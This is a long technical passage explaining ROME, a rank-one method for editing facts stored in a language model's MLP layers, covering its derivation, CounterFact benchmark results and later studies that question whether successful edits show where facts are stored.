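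The evidence for the per-neuron reading came from a 16-layer model with 4,096 neurons per layer. Graduate students read the 25 text passages that activated each of 160 sampled neurons most strongly, and found at least one recurring pattern for every neuron. One neuron in the first layer responded to text ending in "substitutes", and one in the last layer to passages about television shows. The columns of W were harder to interpret. In the upper layers, the word that a column favoured most matched the next word of the passage that activated the neuron most strongly in at most 3.5% of cases, though this is far above chance.

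In the same experiments, a typical input activated between 10% and 50% of a layer's neurons. In at least 68% of cases, the word that the layer's output favoured most was not the top word of any single column of W. These results make it reasonable to treat the whole activation vector as the key, but they don't show that W stores one value per subject.

Mathematically, the per-neuron reading is also a linear associative memory. Let eᵢ be the activation vector in which neuron i is 1 and all others are 0. Then

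W = w₁e₁ᵀ + w₂e₂ᵀ + … + w_D e_Dᵀ

which is a correlation-matrix memory with D orthogonal keys and no crosstalk. Its keys are not vectors that the MLP normally meets, since real inputs activate hundreds of neurons at once. So the same matrix can be a memory for at least two quite different lists of pairs.

The two readings imply different effects from changing the weights. If each neuron is a memory, altering one column should change the response to one kind of text. On their project page, Meng and colleagues instead describe memories as "rank-one slices of parameter space". On that view, altering one column should slightly damage many facts, and changing one fact cleanly requires a small change to almost every column.

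### Five claims in one proposal

Meng and colleagues present the linear-memory model as a single hypothesis, but it combines five claims that could be true or false separately:

1. Each subject has a characteristic key. The hidden activations at the last token of "Space Needle" are similar in every text where the name appears, and different from those of other subjects.
2. The value carries the subject's attributes. The MLP's output at that token contains the city, along with other facts about the tower, in a form that later layers can use.
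3. W is the least-squares solution for the stored pairs.
4. The covariance of activations on ordinary text can stand in for the covariance of the stored keys.
5. The output matrix of one layer is enough to hold a fact.

The claim about keys is an idealization, as Meng and colleagues recognize. The activations at a subject's last token vary with the words before it, so the researchers average them over several short random texts that end with the subject's name. The average is a useful key only if the individual activation vectors lie close to it.

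To store a new fact, Meng and colleagues search for an output vector that makes the rest of the network give the desired answer, rather than reading a value off the weights. A value in this sense is any vector that leads the later layers to the desired answer, and they say they do not fully understand how such vectors represent attributes.

The derivation of the edit assumes the least-squares claim and that C has an inverse. If the stored keys were only the subjects of facts, and a layer held fewer than 6,400 of them, KKᵀ would have no inverse. The estimate from 100,000 Wikipedia activations avoids this problem, because that many vectors can span all 6,400 dimensions. But common words and punctuation contribute far more to that estimate than names of towers do.

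Meng and colleagues claim that one layer is enough to store a fact, and they conjecture that any of the middle layers could store it equivalently. They based this conjecture on earlier experiments in which swapping the order of transformer layers barely changed the model's behaviour. The conjecture leaves open where training actually stored the fact.

### Every matrix is a least-squares memory for its own outputs

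The least-squares claim sounds like the most specific of the five, but without further conditions it is true of every matrix. Take any W and any set of keys K, and let the values be the outputs that W already gives, V = WK. Then

WKKᵀ = (WK)Kᵀ = VKᵀ

‖WK − V‖² = 0

The first line is the normal equation, and the second shows that the recall error is as small as possible. Neither line uses any property of W, so both hold even for a matrix of random numbers.

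For example, let W have the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and take the keys (1, 0) and (1, 1). The outputs are (1, 3) and (3, 7). If we treat these outputs as the stored values, VKᵀ and WKKᵀ both have the rows (4, 3) and (10, 7), so the normal equation holds even though we chose W arbitrarily and never stored these pairs in it.

Allowing for recall errors doesn't make the claim any stronger. If there are more than D pairs, we can add to the values any errors E with EKᵀ = 0, and W is still the least-squares solution for the new values. The claim has content only if something other than W determines the pairs.

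Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MLPs are Hebbians*, prove a closely related result, their Theorem 3.1. Take N inputs to an MLP, with activation vectors k₁, …, k_N and outputs m₁, …, m_N, and suppose that C has an inverse. Then for any input, whether or not it is among the N, the MLP's output is

Wq = Σᵢ mᵢ (kᵢᵀC⁻¹q)

where q is that input's activation vector. "Hebbian" is another name for a correlation-matrix memory, and the right-hand side is such a memory with C⁻¹ inserted between each stored key and the query. This insertion is called whitening. It has the same effect as rescaling the activations so that they vary equally in all directions. The proof takes one line, because mᵢ = Wkᵢ:

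Σᵢ Wkᵢkᵢᵀ C⁻¹q = WCC⁻¹q = Wq

The formula is the least-squares solution VKᵀC⁻¹, with the MLP's own outputs as the values. It also covers gated MLPs.

In the example above, the query (0, 1) is not a stored key. The formula gives the two stored outputs the weights −1 and 1, so the answer is (3, 7) − (1, 3) = (2, 4), which is what W returns. The formula works for unseen queries because C has an inverse only if the keys span the whole space, and the outputs for such a set of keys completely determine a linear map. In GPT-2 XL, any 6,400 linearly independent activation vectors, paired with their outputs, would reproduce the same W, whether they came from sentences about landmarks, computer code or random tokens. We therefore can't use the theorem to determine which pairs a trained MLP stores.

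This result requires whitening. Without it, the sum of outer products is WC, which is a multiple of W only if C stretches every row of W by the same factor without changing its direction. The claim that W is a plain correlation matrix for its own inputs and outputs may therefore be false for a real MLP, although the whitened version always holds.

Garcia and colleagues use the theorem to design MLPs. The number kᵢᵀC⁻¹q measures how similar a query is to a stored input, so designing a good fact-storing MLP means choosing a good measure of similarity. Their main results concern how many facts such MLPs can hold. They note that their analysis covers MLPs they built themselves, in a single-layer transformer, and does not yet extend to pretrained language models.

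Training itself determines one list of key-value pairs. *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited* shows that any linear layer trained by gradient descent can be written in terms of its training data. Each step changes W by outer products of the form −ηgkᵀ, where η is the learning rate, k is an activation vector and g is the gradient of the training error with respect to the MLP's output. With plain gradient descent, the final matrix is therefore the initial one plus the sum of all these products. This list differs from the one the linear-memory model describes because its values are corrections to the MLP's output, not descriptions of subjects. It also has a pair for every training token, and the early keys came from a network whose other weights were still changing.

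The least-squares claim is empty, but this doesn't harm the editing method. If V = WK, minimizing the recall error of the new matrix Ŵ is the same as minimizing ‖ŴK − WK‖², the change in the layer's outputs. Bau and colleagues started from this goal before they introduced the idea of a memory. They wanted to change one rule and leave the layer's other outputs as they were. The algebra of the edit therefore works for any matrix, whatever training stored in it.

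### What could count against each claim

To test the least-squares claim, an experimenter has to obtain the values without using W. The keys already meet this condition because the network computes k before it multiplies by W. The experimenter could find each value by searching for the output vector that leads the later layers to produce correct answers to a range of questions about the subject. If W is the least-squares memory for these pairs, its errors V − WK must be uncorrelated with the keys, so (V − WK)Kᵀ should be close to zero. A systematic correlation between the errors and the keys would count against the claim.

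There is little reason to expect training to produce such a matrix. Language models learn by predicting the next word, and the training objective contains no target vector for any MLP. Garcia and colleagues showed that the objective matters by storing 16,384 book-author pairs in a small MLP and training a one-layer transformer around it. When they trained the MLP to match each author's vector with least squared error, the transformer named the right author 99.8% of the time. When they trained an MLP of the same size only to make the right author the most probable answer, it was perfect on its own, but accuracy fell to about 90% inside the transformer. So an MLP can rank the right answer first for every fact and still not return the vectors that a least-squares memory is fit to return.

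If each subject has a characteristic key, the activations for "Space Needle" in two different texts should be closer together than those for two different landmarks. This distance should count only differences that change W's output, since only those can disturb recall. W maps 6,400 dimensions to 1,600, so the activations can vary along at least 4,800 independent directions without changing the output.

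One way to test the claim that the value carries the attributes is to replace the MLP output at the end of "Space Needle" with the output for another landmark, then ask the model about the city, the architect and the height. If the answers don't change, the attributes come from somewhere else. If only the city changes, the output carries some of them. Geva and colleagues found that attention heads encode some links between subjects and attributes in their own weights, which already rules out the strongest version of the claim, that MLP outputs supply every attribute.

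In principle, researchers can easily check whether Wikipedia activations are a good substitute for the stored keys when estimating C. They can estimate C again from the last tokens of many subjects and compare the direction of C⁻¹k under the two estimates for the same key k. Only the direction matters, because the overall scale of C cancels in the edit. If the directions differ a lot, ordinary text is a poor substitute. It may still be the better choice for editing, since an editor wants to protect the model's behaviour on all text and not only its facts.

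The claim that one layer is enough could mean that one layer can be made to hold a fact, or that training stored each fact in a single layer. If changing a single matrix failed to insert new facts, that would be evidence against the first reading. Causal tracing already provides evidence against the second, because restoring one MLP's output did almost nothing. Meng and colleagues concluded from this that the decisive information accumulates across layers. The stronger conjecture, that all middle layers are interchangeable, predicts that the same edit would work about equally well in any of them.

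## How is a fact rewritten under the model, and how well does it work?

To make a model place the Space Needle in Paris, ROME replaces the output matrix W of one layer with a new matrix Ŵ that returns a chosen value v* for the Space Needle's key k*. Meng and colleagues compute Ŵ with a formula that needs only two new vectors, k* and v*, for each fact.

### Deriving the edit

Let K and V hold the keys and values already in the memory. The problem is to

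minimize ½‖ŴK − V‖² subject to Ŵk* = v*

The factor ½ doesn't affect the solution and only tidies the derivative. The standard tool for such problems is the Lagrangian, which combines the error and the constraint in one expression. It gives each of the H equations in the constraint its own multiplier, and these multipliers form the vector Λ:

L = ½‖ŴK − V‖² − Λᵀ(Ŵk* − v*)

At the solution, no small change to Ŵ alters L to first order. The error term contributes (ŴK − V)Kᵀ to the derivative, as it did for the normal equation, and the constraint contributes −Λk*ᵀ. Setting their sum to zero gives

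ŴKKᵀ = VKᵀ + Λk*ᵀ

The old matrix satisfies the normal equation WKKᵀ = VKᵀ. Subtracting it removes the unknown values V:

(Ŵ − W)C = Λk*ᵀ

C is symmetric, so if it has an inverse, multiplying both sides by it gives the edit:

Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ

The constraint determines Λ. Applying the new matrix to k* has to give v*, so Wk* + Λ(C⁻¹k*)ᵀk* = v*, and therefore

Λ = (v* − Wk*) / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*)

The numerator is the output we want minus the output W gives now. The denominator is a single number. The correction is an outer product, so it has rank one. In GPT-2 XL it changes nearly all 10.24 million entries of the matrix, yet 8,000 numbers determine it: 1,600 in Λ and 6,400 in C⁻¹k*.

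### Why the edit uses C⁻¹k* instead of k*

Many rank-one changes to W would satisfy the constraint, because W + (v* − Wk*)uᵀ maps k* to v* for any u with uᵀk* = 1. The obvious choice, u = k*/‖k*‖², gives the error-correcting step used in the adaptive memories of the 1970s.

The choice of u matters for every other query. For a query q, the output shifts by (v* − Wk*) multiplied by the number uᵀq. All queries therefore move in the same direction and differ only in how far they move. To protect the stored pairs, u should have the smallest possible overlaps with their keys, which means minimizing

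Σⱼ (uᵀkⱼ)² = uᵀCu

while keeping uᵀk* = 1. The solution is C⁻¹k*, rescaled. Multiplying by C⁻¹ shrinks the part of k* that lies along directions many keys share, and enlarges the part along directions that few keys use. Kowshik and Feucht call the result the "unskewed" direction of the key.

The two-pair memory from before shows the difference. It stores the value (1, 0) for k₁ = (1, 0) and (0, 1) for k₂ = (0.6, 0.8), and its least-squares matrix has rows (1, −0.75) and (0, 1.25). Suppose we want to change the first value to (0, 1).

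1. The covariance C has the rows (1.36, 0.48) and (0.48, 0.64). Its inverse has the rows (1, −0.75) and (−0.75, 2.125).
2. This gives C⁻¹k₁ = (1, −0.75). Its inner product with k₁ is 1, and its inner product with k₂ is 0.6 − 0.6 = 0.
3. The current output for k₁ is (1, 0), so Λ = (0, 1) − (1, 0) = (−1, 1).
4. The correction Λ(C⁻¹k₁)ᵀ has the rows (−1, 0.75) and (1, −0.75). Adding it to W gives a matrix with the rows (0, 0) and (1, 0.5).

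| | Edit along C⁻¹k₁ | Edit along k₁ |
|---|---|---|
| Rows of the new matrix | (0, 0) and (1, 0.5) | (0, −0.75) and (1, 1.25) |
| Output for k₁, should be (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Output for k₂, should be (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (−0.6, 1.6) |

Both edits store the new value. The edit along k₁ also shifts the output for k₂ by (−0.6, 0.6), because the two keys overlap by 0.6.

Leaving the other outputs unchanged depends on the memory not being overfull. If we add a third key, (0, 1), no vector u in the plane can have an inner product of 1 with k₁ and 0 with both other keys. The formula now gives u = (1, −0.29), which shifts the output for k₂ by about 0.37 of the requested change and the output for the third key by about −0.29 of it. An edit along k₁ would shift the output for k₂ by 0.6 of the requested change and leave the third key's output alone, but its summed squared error would be higher,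 at 0.72 against 0.44 for the formula.

In general, the smallest total disturbance that any edit can achieve is

‖v* − Wk*‖² / (k*ᵀC⁻¹k*)

summed over all the stored keys, including k* if it is one of them. An edit is therefore cheap when the new value is close to the old one, or when the subject's key points in a direction that other activations rarely use. Since ordinary text produces far more than 6,400 different activation vectors, an edit to GPT-2 XL always disturbs something.

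### Finding a key and a value for a real fact

In the released code documented in *Rank-One Model Editing (ROME)*, an edit request consists of three strings: a prompt with a gap for the subject ("{} plays the sport of"), the subject ("LeBron James"), and the new answer ("football"). The method has to turn these strings into vectors.

Meng and colleagues obtain k* by averaging the activations at the subject's last token over texts with different random prefixes generated by the model. They report using 50 prefixes of 2 to 10 tokens in the main text but 20 in the appendix, half of them 5 tokens long and half 10. The number of prefixes matters little. ROME's combined score was normally 89.2. It did not change with three times as many prefixes, rose to 89.3 when prefixes of 50 tokens were added, and fell to 86.1 with no prefix.

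Because k* is an average, no real sentence produces exactly this vector. For the activation vector k that a sentence produces at the end of "Space Needle", the edit changes the output by only the fraction k*ᵀC⁻¹k / k*ᵀC⁻¹k* of the change at k*, so the edit works in new sentences only if this fraction stays near 1.

The value comes from a search. The weights stay fixed while an optimizer adjusts a vector z of 1,600 numbers, which stands in for the MLP's output at the subject's last token. The rest of the network computes onward from z. The quantity that the optimizer minimizes has two parts:

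- the average of −log P(new answer) over the prompt with the different random prefixes, which is small when the model confidently predicts "Paris" after "The Space Needle is located in";
- a penalty for changing what the model predicts after "Space Needle is a".

The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. It compares the model's predictions with z in place to those of the unmodified model. Meng and colleagues multiply it by 100. Without the penalty, a vector could produce "Paris" by making the model treat the tower as something else, such as a French newspaper. The search takes at most 20 steps and stops early once the total loss is small enough. The whole edit takes about two seconds on a single GPU.

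The penalty covers only one prompt, so it protects the model's knowledge of what kind of thing the subject is better than it protects details such as height or architect. Even this protection sometimes fails. After Meng and colleagues edited GPT-2 XL to name Microsoft as the developer of the video game *Sonic Drift 2*, the model described the game as a standard for Microsoft Office, an error they call essence drift. The 6-billion-parameter GPT-J still treated it as a game after the same edit.

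The covariance C doesn't depend on the fact, so the researchers compute it once per model and reuse it. They use 100,000 Wikipedia activations, about 16 for each of the 6,400 dimensions. Activations from neighbouring tokens in an article are similar, so the sample contains less independent information than its size suggests.

### How CounterFact tests an edit

On zsRE, an existing question-answering benchmark, ROME made GPT-2 XL give the new answer 99.8% of the time. The model's accuracy on unrelated questions stayed at 24.2%, the same as before the edit. Meng and colleagues did not find this reassuring, because the unrelated questions came from random records of the dataset, whereas an edit to one subject is most likely to affect similar subjects. The zsRE edits also insert true facts, which the model may already partly know.

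They therefore built CounterFact, a set of 21,919 false statements, each of which a model should initially find less likely than the truth. One record moves the headquarters of Gazi University from Ankara to Glasgow. The test has several parts, and most of them compare two probabilities:

- Efficacy is the share of records for which the edited model gives "Glasgow" a higher probability than "Ankara" after the prompt used for the edit.
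- The paraphrase score makes the same comparison for two other wordings, such as "Gazi University is headquartered in". The search for v* never sees these.
- The neighbourhood score covers up to ten other subjects for which the original answer is true. For institutions such as the Turkish Historical Society, "Ankara" should remain more likely than "Glasgow".

The researchers also had the edited models continue prompts such as "Gazi University's headquarters is surrounded by". They measured how repetitive the text was and how similar it was to Wikipedia articles about things actually in Glasgow.

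### The results of 2022

Meng and colleagues ran the test on 7,500 records with GPT-2 XL and on 2,000 with GPT-J, restoring the original weights after each edit. They compared ROME with several alternatives. Fine-tuning changes the output matrix of one layer by gradient descent until the model predicts the new answer. Constrained fine-tuning does the same but keeps every weight close to its original value. Knowledge Neurons, which Dai and colleagues published for BERT, is based on the idea that single neurons hold facts. It selects roughly ten neurons or fewer that contribute to an answer and adds scaled word vectors to their output weights.

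| Model | Method | Efficacy | Paraphrase | Neighbourhood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | No edit | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| | Fine-tuning | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| | Constrained fine-tuning | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 |
| | Knowledge Neurons | 28.7 | 28.0 | 72.9 |
| | ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |
| GPT-J | No edit | 16.3 | 18.6 | 83.0 |
| | Fine-tuning | 100.0 | 96.6 | 10.3 |
| | Constrained fine-tuning | 99.6 | 47.9 | 78.6 |
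| | ROME | 99.9 | 99.1 | 78.9 |

Fine-tuning stored the new fact but also changed the answers for neighbouring subjects. In GPT-J, only 10.3% of the comparisons for these neighbours were still right. Constraining the weights protected the neighbours, but the model then often failed to give the new fact when the prompt was reworded. ROME handled rewording well and largely protected the neighbours, whose score fell by 2.7 points in GPT-2 XL and 4.1 points in GPT-J.

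In Meng and colleagues' tests, the Knowledge Neurons method barely changed the model's answers. This is weak evidence against the view that single neurons store facts, because the tests used another group's reimplementation, with its default settings, on a kind of model that Dai and colleagues had not designed the method for.

The scores record only which of two answers is more likely, not by how much. After a ROME edit of GPT-2 XL, the new answer's probability exceeded the old one's by an average of 97.9 percentage points for the original prompt, but by 62.7 points for the paraphrases. For neighbouring subjects, the margin in favour of the right answer was only 5.0 points before any edit, and ROME reduced it to 4.2.

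Freely generated text gives a better idea of how widely an edit affects a model's output. After Meng and colleagues edited GPT-2 XL to place Liberty Island in Scotland, the model described Loch Lomond as nearby. When they changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine, it described him as the inventor of the first vaccine and a collaborator of the physician Joseph Lister. It still described the physicist Robert Millikan as working in astronomy, as it had before the edit. An edited model thus invents details that fit the new fact, and Meng and colleagues warn that these details are likely to be false.

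Fifteen volunteers also ranked passages that GPT-2 XL wrote after 50 different edits, without knowing which method had produced each passage. They were 1.8 times more likely to rate ROME's text as more consistent with the new fact than text from constrained fine-tuning, but 1.3 times less likely to rate it as more fluent. The automatic measure of repetitiveness had missed this difference in fluency, giving the two methods almost the same score.

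### Which layer and which token

Meng and colleagues also applied the edit at every combination of layer and token position in GPT-2 XL. Edits worked best at the subject's last token, where generalization to paraphrases peaked at layer 18, next to the centre of the MLP effect in causal tracing. There, edits in the middle layers also disturbed neighbouring subjects least. At other tokens, edits either failed to carry over to new wordings or affected other subjects. These results contradict the strongest form of their conjecture, that the middle layers are completely interchangeable, although a range of them worked reasonably well.

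The best layer also depends on the editing method. Meng and colleagues tuned two fine-tuning baselines that change the same kind of matrix as ROME. On the 50 records they used for tuning, plain fine-tuning of GPT-2 XL worked best at layer 1 and the constrained version at layer 0.

An edit to the attention weights at layer 33, near the centre of attention's effect at the end of the prompt, made the model complete "The Eiffel Tower is located in" with Rome. But when asked what the Eiffel Tower is, this model called it a symbol of France and wrote about events in Paris, whereas the model edited with ROME called it the symbol of Rome. The two results fit the idea that the middle MLPs supply information about the subject and late attention helps choose the next word. Whether they show that training stored the fact in those MLPs is a separate question.

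### Single edits on newer models

ROME still scores highly when researchers repeat the 2022 kind of test on newer models. Jeong, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *STEAM*, used an extension of CounterFact with harder questions and averaged three runs:

| Model | Efficacy | Paraphrase | Neighbourhood | Multi-step questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J (6B) | 100.0 | 99.5 | 79.1 | 32.4 |
| Qwen2 (7B) | 99.8 | 97.9 | 85.8 | 45.4 |
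| Llama 3 (8B) | 100.0 | 99.0 | 85.9 | 42.8 |

The GPT-J row is very close to the figures from 2022. The other two models' higher neighbourhood scores don't necessarily mean that their edits were cleaner, since newer models may have answered more questions about the neighbours correctly before editing. The last column counts questions that require the new fact as one step in a longer inference, and ROME succeeds on fewer than half of them. Jeong and colleagues left out records whose new answer the model had learned little about, so the sample favours well-known places and people.

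*Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing* (2025) reports similar results for Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on three sets of questions derived from zsRE. After editing with ROME, the model always gave the new answer to the original question, and it gave the new answer for 95% to 98% of the rephrased questions.

*Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* tests a ROME-based editor on the diffusion model Dream-7B. The editor scored 94.8 on the edit itself, 72.1 on paraphrases and 74.5 on neighbours. ROME's formula therefore also works outside the family of models for which Meng and colleagues derived it, though less well when the new facts are reworded.

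Most of these numbers come from tests that give the model a lot of help, as Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) explain in *The Mirage of Model Editing*. In the usual test, the experimenter feeds the model the correct answer token by token, so one wrong token cannot cause an error in the next. The test also ignores anything past the length of the correct answer and gives partial credit for matching tokens. Yang and colleagues instead added a task instruction to the question, let the model write until it stopped on its own, and had another language model judge the answer.

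They compared the two tests on CounterFact and on QAEdit, a new set of ordinary quiz questions. From QAEdit they used only questions that the unedited model had answered wrongly, so here the edits corrected mistakes instead of inserting falsehoods. Each edit started from the original weights. They used a corrected version of ROME, because the original code computes its keys inconsistently. The table gives the percentage of correct answers:

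| Model | Test | CounterFact, edited question | CounterFact, rephrased | QAEdit, edited question | QAEdit, rephrased |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-chat | usual | 99.6 | 45.2 | 95.5 | 74.4 |
| | realistic | 83.6 | 42.0 | 58.5 | 41.1 |
| Mistral-7b | usual | 96.5 | 46.6 | 84.5 | 73.5 |
| | realistic | 86.6 | 48.8 | 55.5 | 43.5 |
| Llama-3-8b | usual | 99.9 | 42.2 | 98.7 | 86.5 |
| | realistic | 87.7 | 49.1 | 69.1 | 57.0 |

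Measured accuracy fell most when the model's answers were no longer cut off at the length of the correct one. Yang and colleagues tested this in a controlled comparison on 3,000 QAEdit questions, using ROME to edit Llama-3-8b. Without a task instruction, the judge accepted 95.4% of the answers that were cut off, but only 47.8% when the model stopped by itself. With the instruction, the figures were 78.3% and 55.6%. Edited models often gave the right answer and then repeated it, added something irrelevant or contradicted it.

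Yang and colleagues found low paraphrase scores on CounterFact even under the usual test. Their score for Llama 3 8B was 42.2%, while Jeong and colleagues found 99.0% with ROME and 98.4% with the corrected version, so the correction can't explain the gap. The gap is probably due to scoring. Yang and colleagues count matches with the new answer, whereas the original CounterFact score only measures whether the new answer is more probable than the old one. After an edit, "Glasgow" can easily be more probable than "Ankara" in a rephrased prompt while a third word is more probable than both. So an edit that returns the exact value for k* may only make the new answer more probable than the old one when different wording changes the activation vector.

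ROME's advantage over fine-tuning also shrank. On the realistic QAEdit test, a newer form of fine-tuning got 61.1%, 56.2% and 56.0% of the edited questions right on the three models, against 58.5%, 55.5% and 69.1% for ROME. On the rephrased questions, fine-tuning did better on Llama 2 and Mistral, and the two methods were nearly equal on Llama 3. Yang and colleagues found that single edits did little damage to other knowledge. But for QAEdit they checked this with unrelated questions from zsRE, so we can't tell whether fine-tuning still spoils answers about neighbouring subjects, its main weakness in 2022.

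## Does a successful edit show that facts are stored this way?

ROME began as a test of the linear-memory model. Meng and colleagues say they developed it to understand how a network stores knowledge, not as a practical way to update models. They reasoned that if W stores facts as pairs, writing one new pair into it should insert a fact that the model still gives when the question is reworded, without changing facts about neighbouring subjects. ROME largely passed both tests, and it worked best near where causal tracing had found the largest MLP effects. From these results, they concluded that they understood where and how GPT stores factual associations.

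The prediction could have failed, because no change to W could have produced these scores if the MLP outputs at the end of "Space Needle" had no influence on later answers, or if the activations there were the same for every tower. The successful edit rules out both possibilities, but it doesn't show that training stored the original fact in W as a pair.

### What the scores depend on

The model's new answer to the edited prompt is the weakest evidence that facts are stored this way. ROME's formula makes the edited matrix return v* for any nonzero k*, whatever W contains, so it would work equally well on a matrix of random numbers. The search for v* also bypasses W. A perfect efficacy score shows that some vector produces the new answer and that k* is close to the activations the prompt actually produces, but it doesn't show what W stored before the edit.

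Paraphrases and neighbours are harder tests because they involve activation vectors other than k*. The edit shifts the output for another vector k by the fraction f(k) = k*ᵀC⁻¹k / k*ᵀC⁻¹k* of the shift at k*. It generalizes if f stays near 1 for the subject's activations in other sentences, and it leaves neighbours nearly unchanged if f is near 0 for their activations. f does not depend on W. Suppose training had stored only grammatical information in this layer's W, but the activations still varied with the name in the text because lower layers passed it along. An edit could then score well on paraphrases, and the neighbours would keep their old answers, which would come from other layers.

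So good scores mainly support the claim that key vectors for the same name lie close together, and far from those for other names, as measured with C⁻¹. This claim could be false, but it is weaker than the claim that W stores facts. Rewordings that change only the words after the subject leave k unchanged, so they don't test even the weaker claim.

### Edits in layers that tracing does not mark

The match between tracing and editing is a separate and better argument. If tracing shows where a model stores a fact and ROME rewrites the fact there, edits should work best in the layers that tracing identifies. Meng and colleagues found that the two agreed when averaged over many facts. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) checked whether they also agree for individual facts.

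*Does Localization Inform Editing?* uses 652 CounterFact statements that GPT-J completes correctly. It applies causal tracing to each one, restoring MLP outputs five layers at a time, and runs ROME at nine layers. An edit's score is the gain in the new answer's probability divided by the largest possible gain. For example, an edit that raises "Sweden" from 0.02 to 0.90 scores 0.88/0.98, or about 0.90.

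Tracing did not predict success. At layer 6, the usual choice for GPT-J, the correlation between the tracing effect and the edit's score was −0.13, and in most other layers it was close to zero. Hase and colleagues then asked how much of the variation in scores each factor could explain:

| Factor | Share of variance explained |
|---|---|
| Tracing effect | 1.6% |
| Choice of layer | 94.7% |
| Both | 94.8% |

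ROME scored above 96% on average at every tested layer except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. The layer's large share in these percentages probably reflects the failure at the last layer. But the high scores are also a problem for inferring how facts are stored from successful edits. Many facts had their strongest traces in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, and ROME could still overwrite them by editing layer 6. Hase and colleagues got similar results with the paraphrase and neighbourhood scores, with GPT-2 XL and with zsRE.

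They also tried to make editing more like tracing. Instead of inserting a false answer, they used several methods to erase the true answer, strengthen it, or restore the answer the model gives when its input is noisy. Tracing helped noticeably only in the variant that matched it most closely, where the edit had to make the model give the true answer despite noise in the subject's tokens. Even there, it explained just 3% more of the variance than the choice of layer did.

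Their explanation is that information about a subject accumulates over many layers, so a strong enough edit in one layer can override what the others contribute. They offered this cautiously, as a hypothesis ("Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do"), because other work had found that swapping a transformer's layers badly damages the model. That finding also conflicts with the result on which Meng and colleagues based their conjecture that the middle layers are interchangeable. Hase and colleagues still think that tracing correctly shows which activations carry information about a fact, but they think it answers a different question from editing. If so, a successful edit can't confirm a conclusion drawn from tracing.

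Other researchers accept the result but interpret it differently. Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, object to the suggestion that understanding a model's mechanism may not help to change its behaviour. They expect better control from an account that includes attention as well as the MLPs. *Precise Localization of Memories* attributes the result to the imprecision of causal tracing and proposes locating facts at the level of neurons. Neither response supports the argument from ROME's success, because both assume that tracing followed by an MLP edit is inadequate.

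An apparent match can be misleading. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) shows this for a different behaviour, truthfulness, in Alpaca-7B, which has 1,024 attention heads. An earlier method picks the 16 heads whose activations best separate true answers from false ones, then shifts their activations towards the true answers. This worked clearly better than shifting 16 random heads, which seemed to show that truthfulness is located in the chosen heads.

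Wang and Veitch suspected that the comparison was unfair, because the same activation statistics had determined both which heads to choose and how to shift them. So they trained the best rank-one change they could find for each set of heads. With these changes, random heads were often as good as the chosen ones, and both were about as good as adjusting the whole model. Of 24 heads picked at random and edited one at a time, five matched the whole-model result. The experiment shows that an editing method can favour a location for reasons unrelated to storage. ROME may have this bias, since fine-tuning the type of matrix it edits worked best in the first layers. But the experiment concerns attention and truthfulness, so it doesn't show that any MLP can hold any fact.

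### Which wordings an edit reaches

If an edit changed a model's stored knowledge, the model's outputs should reflect everything that follows from the new fact. CounterFact tests only a small part of this. Hase and colleagues point out that its paraphrases always keep the subject's exact wording.

In one of their stricter tests, Niu and colleagues edited a person's field of work and asked for the occupation. After an edit from philosophy to linguistics, for example, the model should complete "Anaxagoras is a" with "linguist". GPT-2 XL passed 52.4% of these tests and Llama 2 passed 58.4%, although both gave the edited answer to the original prompt at least 99.8% of the time. The subject is the same in both sentences, so a poor key is an unlikely cause of the failures. More likely, the search for v* found a vector that promotes the word "linguistics" without much of its meaning.

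Rewording the subject causes a different failure. In one of Niu and colleagues' examples, an edit makes GPT-2 XL recommend a lawyer for a toothache, but the model still recommends a dentist for "tooth pain". "Tooth pain" produces a different activation vector, and f is evidently too small there for the edit to change the answer.

Edits can also change facts they should leave alone. According to *Precise Localization of Memories*, models edited by methods that first locate a fact and then edit it respond to a change of subject but often not to a change of relation. The linear-memory model predicts this for prompts that start with the subject, because the key is complete before the relation appears. An edit meant for one triple therefore replaces the layer's entire output for the subject.

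Niu and colleagues also applied the same tools to grammar, editing GPT-2 XL to continue "The authors near the taxi drivers" with "is" instead of "are". The edit worked, and it also affected "The authors near the dancers", but sentences about pilots kept the correct verb. A model probably doesn't store the plural verb separately for every noun, so if ROME can write an exception for one noun, it can write a key-value pair where none existed. This is only one published example, but it is close to the control missing from the original inference.

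Methods for locating facts give similarly ambiguous results. Niu and colleagues used the procedure from the Knowledge Neurons method to search BERT, an older model that fills in missing words, for neurons responsible for choosing between "this" and "these". They found one neuron for singular words and another for plural ones. Grammar appeared to be concentrated in a few neurons about as strongly as facts had been, and in the same upper layers. But changing these neurons reversed at most 5.2% of the model's choices. Niu and colleagues conclude that MLPs store patterns of word use, which they do not count as knowledge. That depends partly on how one defines knowledge, and a memory of pairs could also store patterns of word use.

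### Does the edit replace the old fact?

The edit only adds a term to W, so subtracting that term would restore the original matrix. Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, investigated whether the term can be found from the edited model alone. They used singular value decomposition, which writes any matrix as a sum of rank-one matrices ordered by size. In GPT-2 XL, the largest of these matched the ROME edit almost perfectly, with a cosine similarity of 0.98 between their rows. The similarity was 0.77 in GPT-J and only 0.20 in Llama 3, where the edit was spread over several of the largest matrices.

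Deleting these large terms often undid the edit:

| Model | Original answer back after deleting one term | Best result with up to 15 terms deleted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 87% | 95% |
| GPT-J | 32% | 80% |
| Llama 3 (8B) | 5% | 80% |
| Qwen2.5 (7B) | 32% | 63% |

Each percentage is the share of 310 edits for which the model's next word was again the one it would have given before the edit. The old answers had evidently survived, but not necessarily in W, since the rest of the network was also intact.

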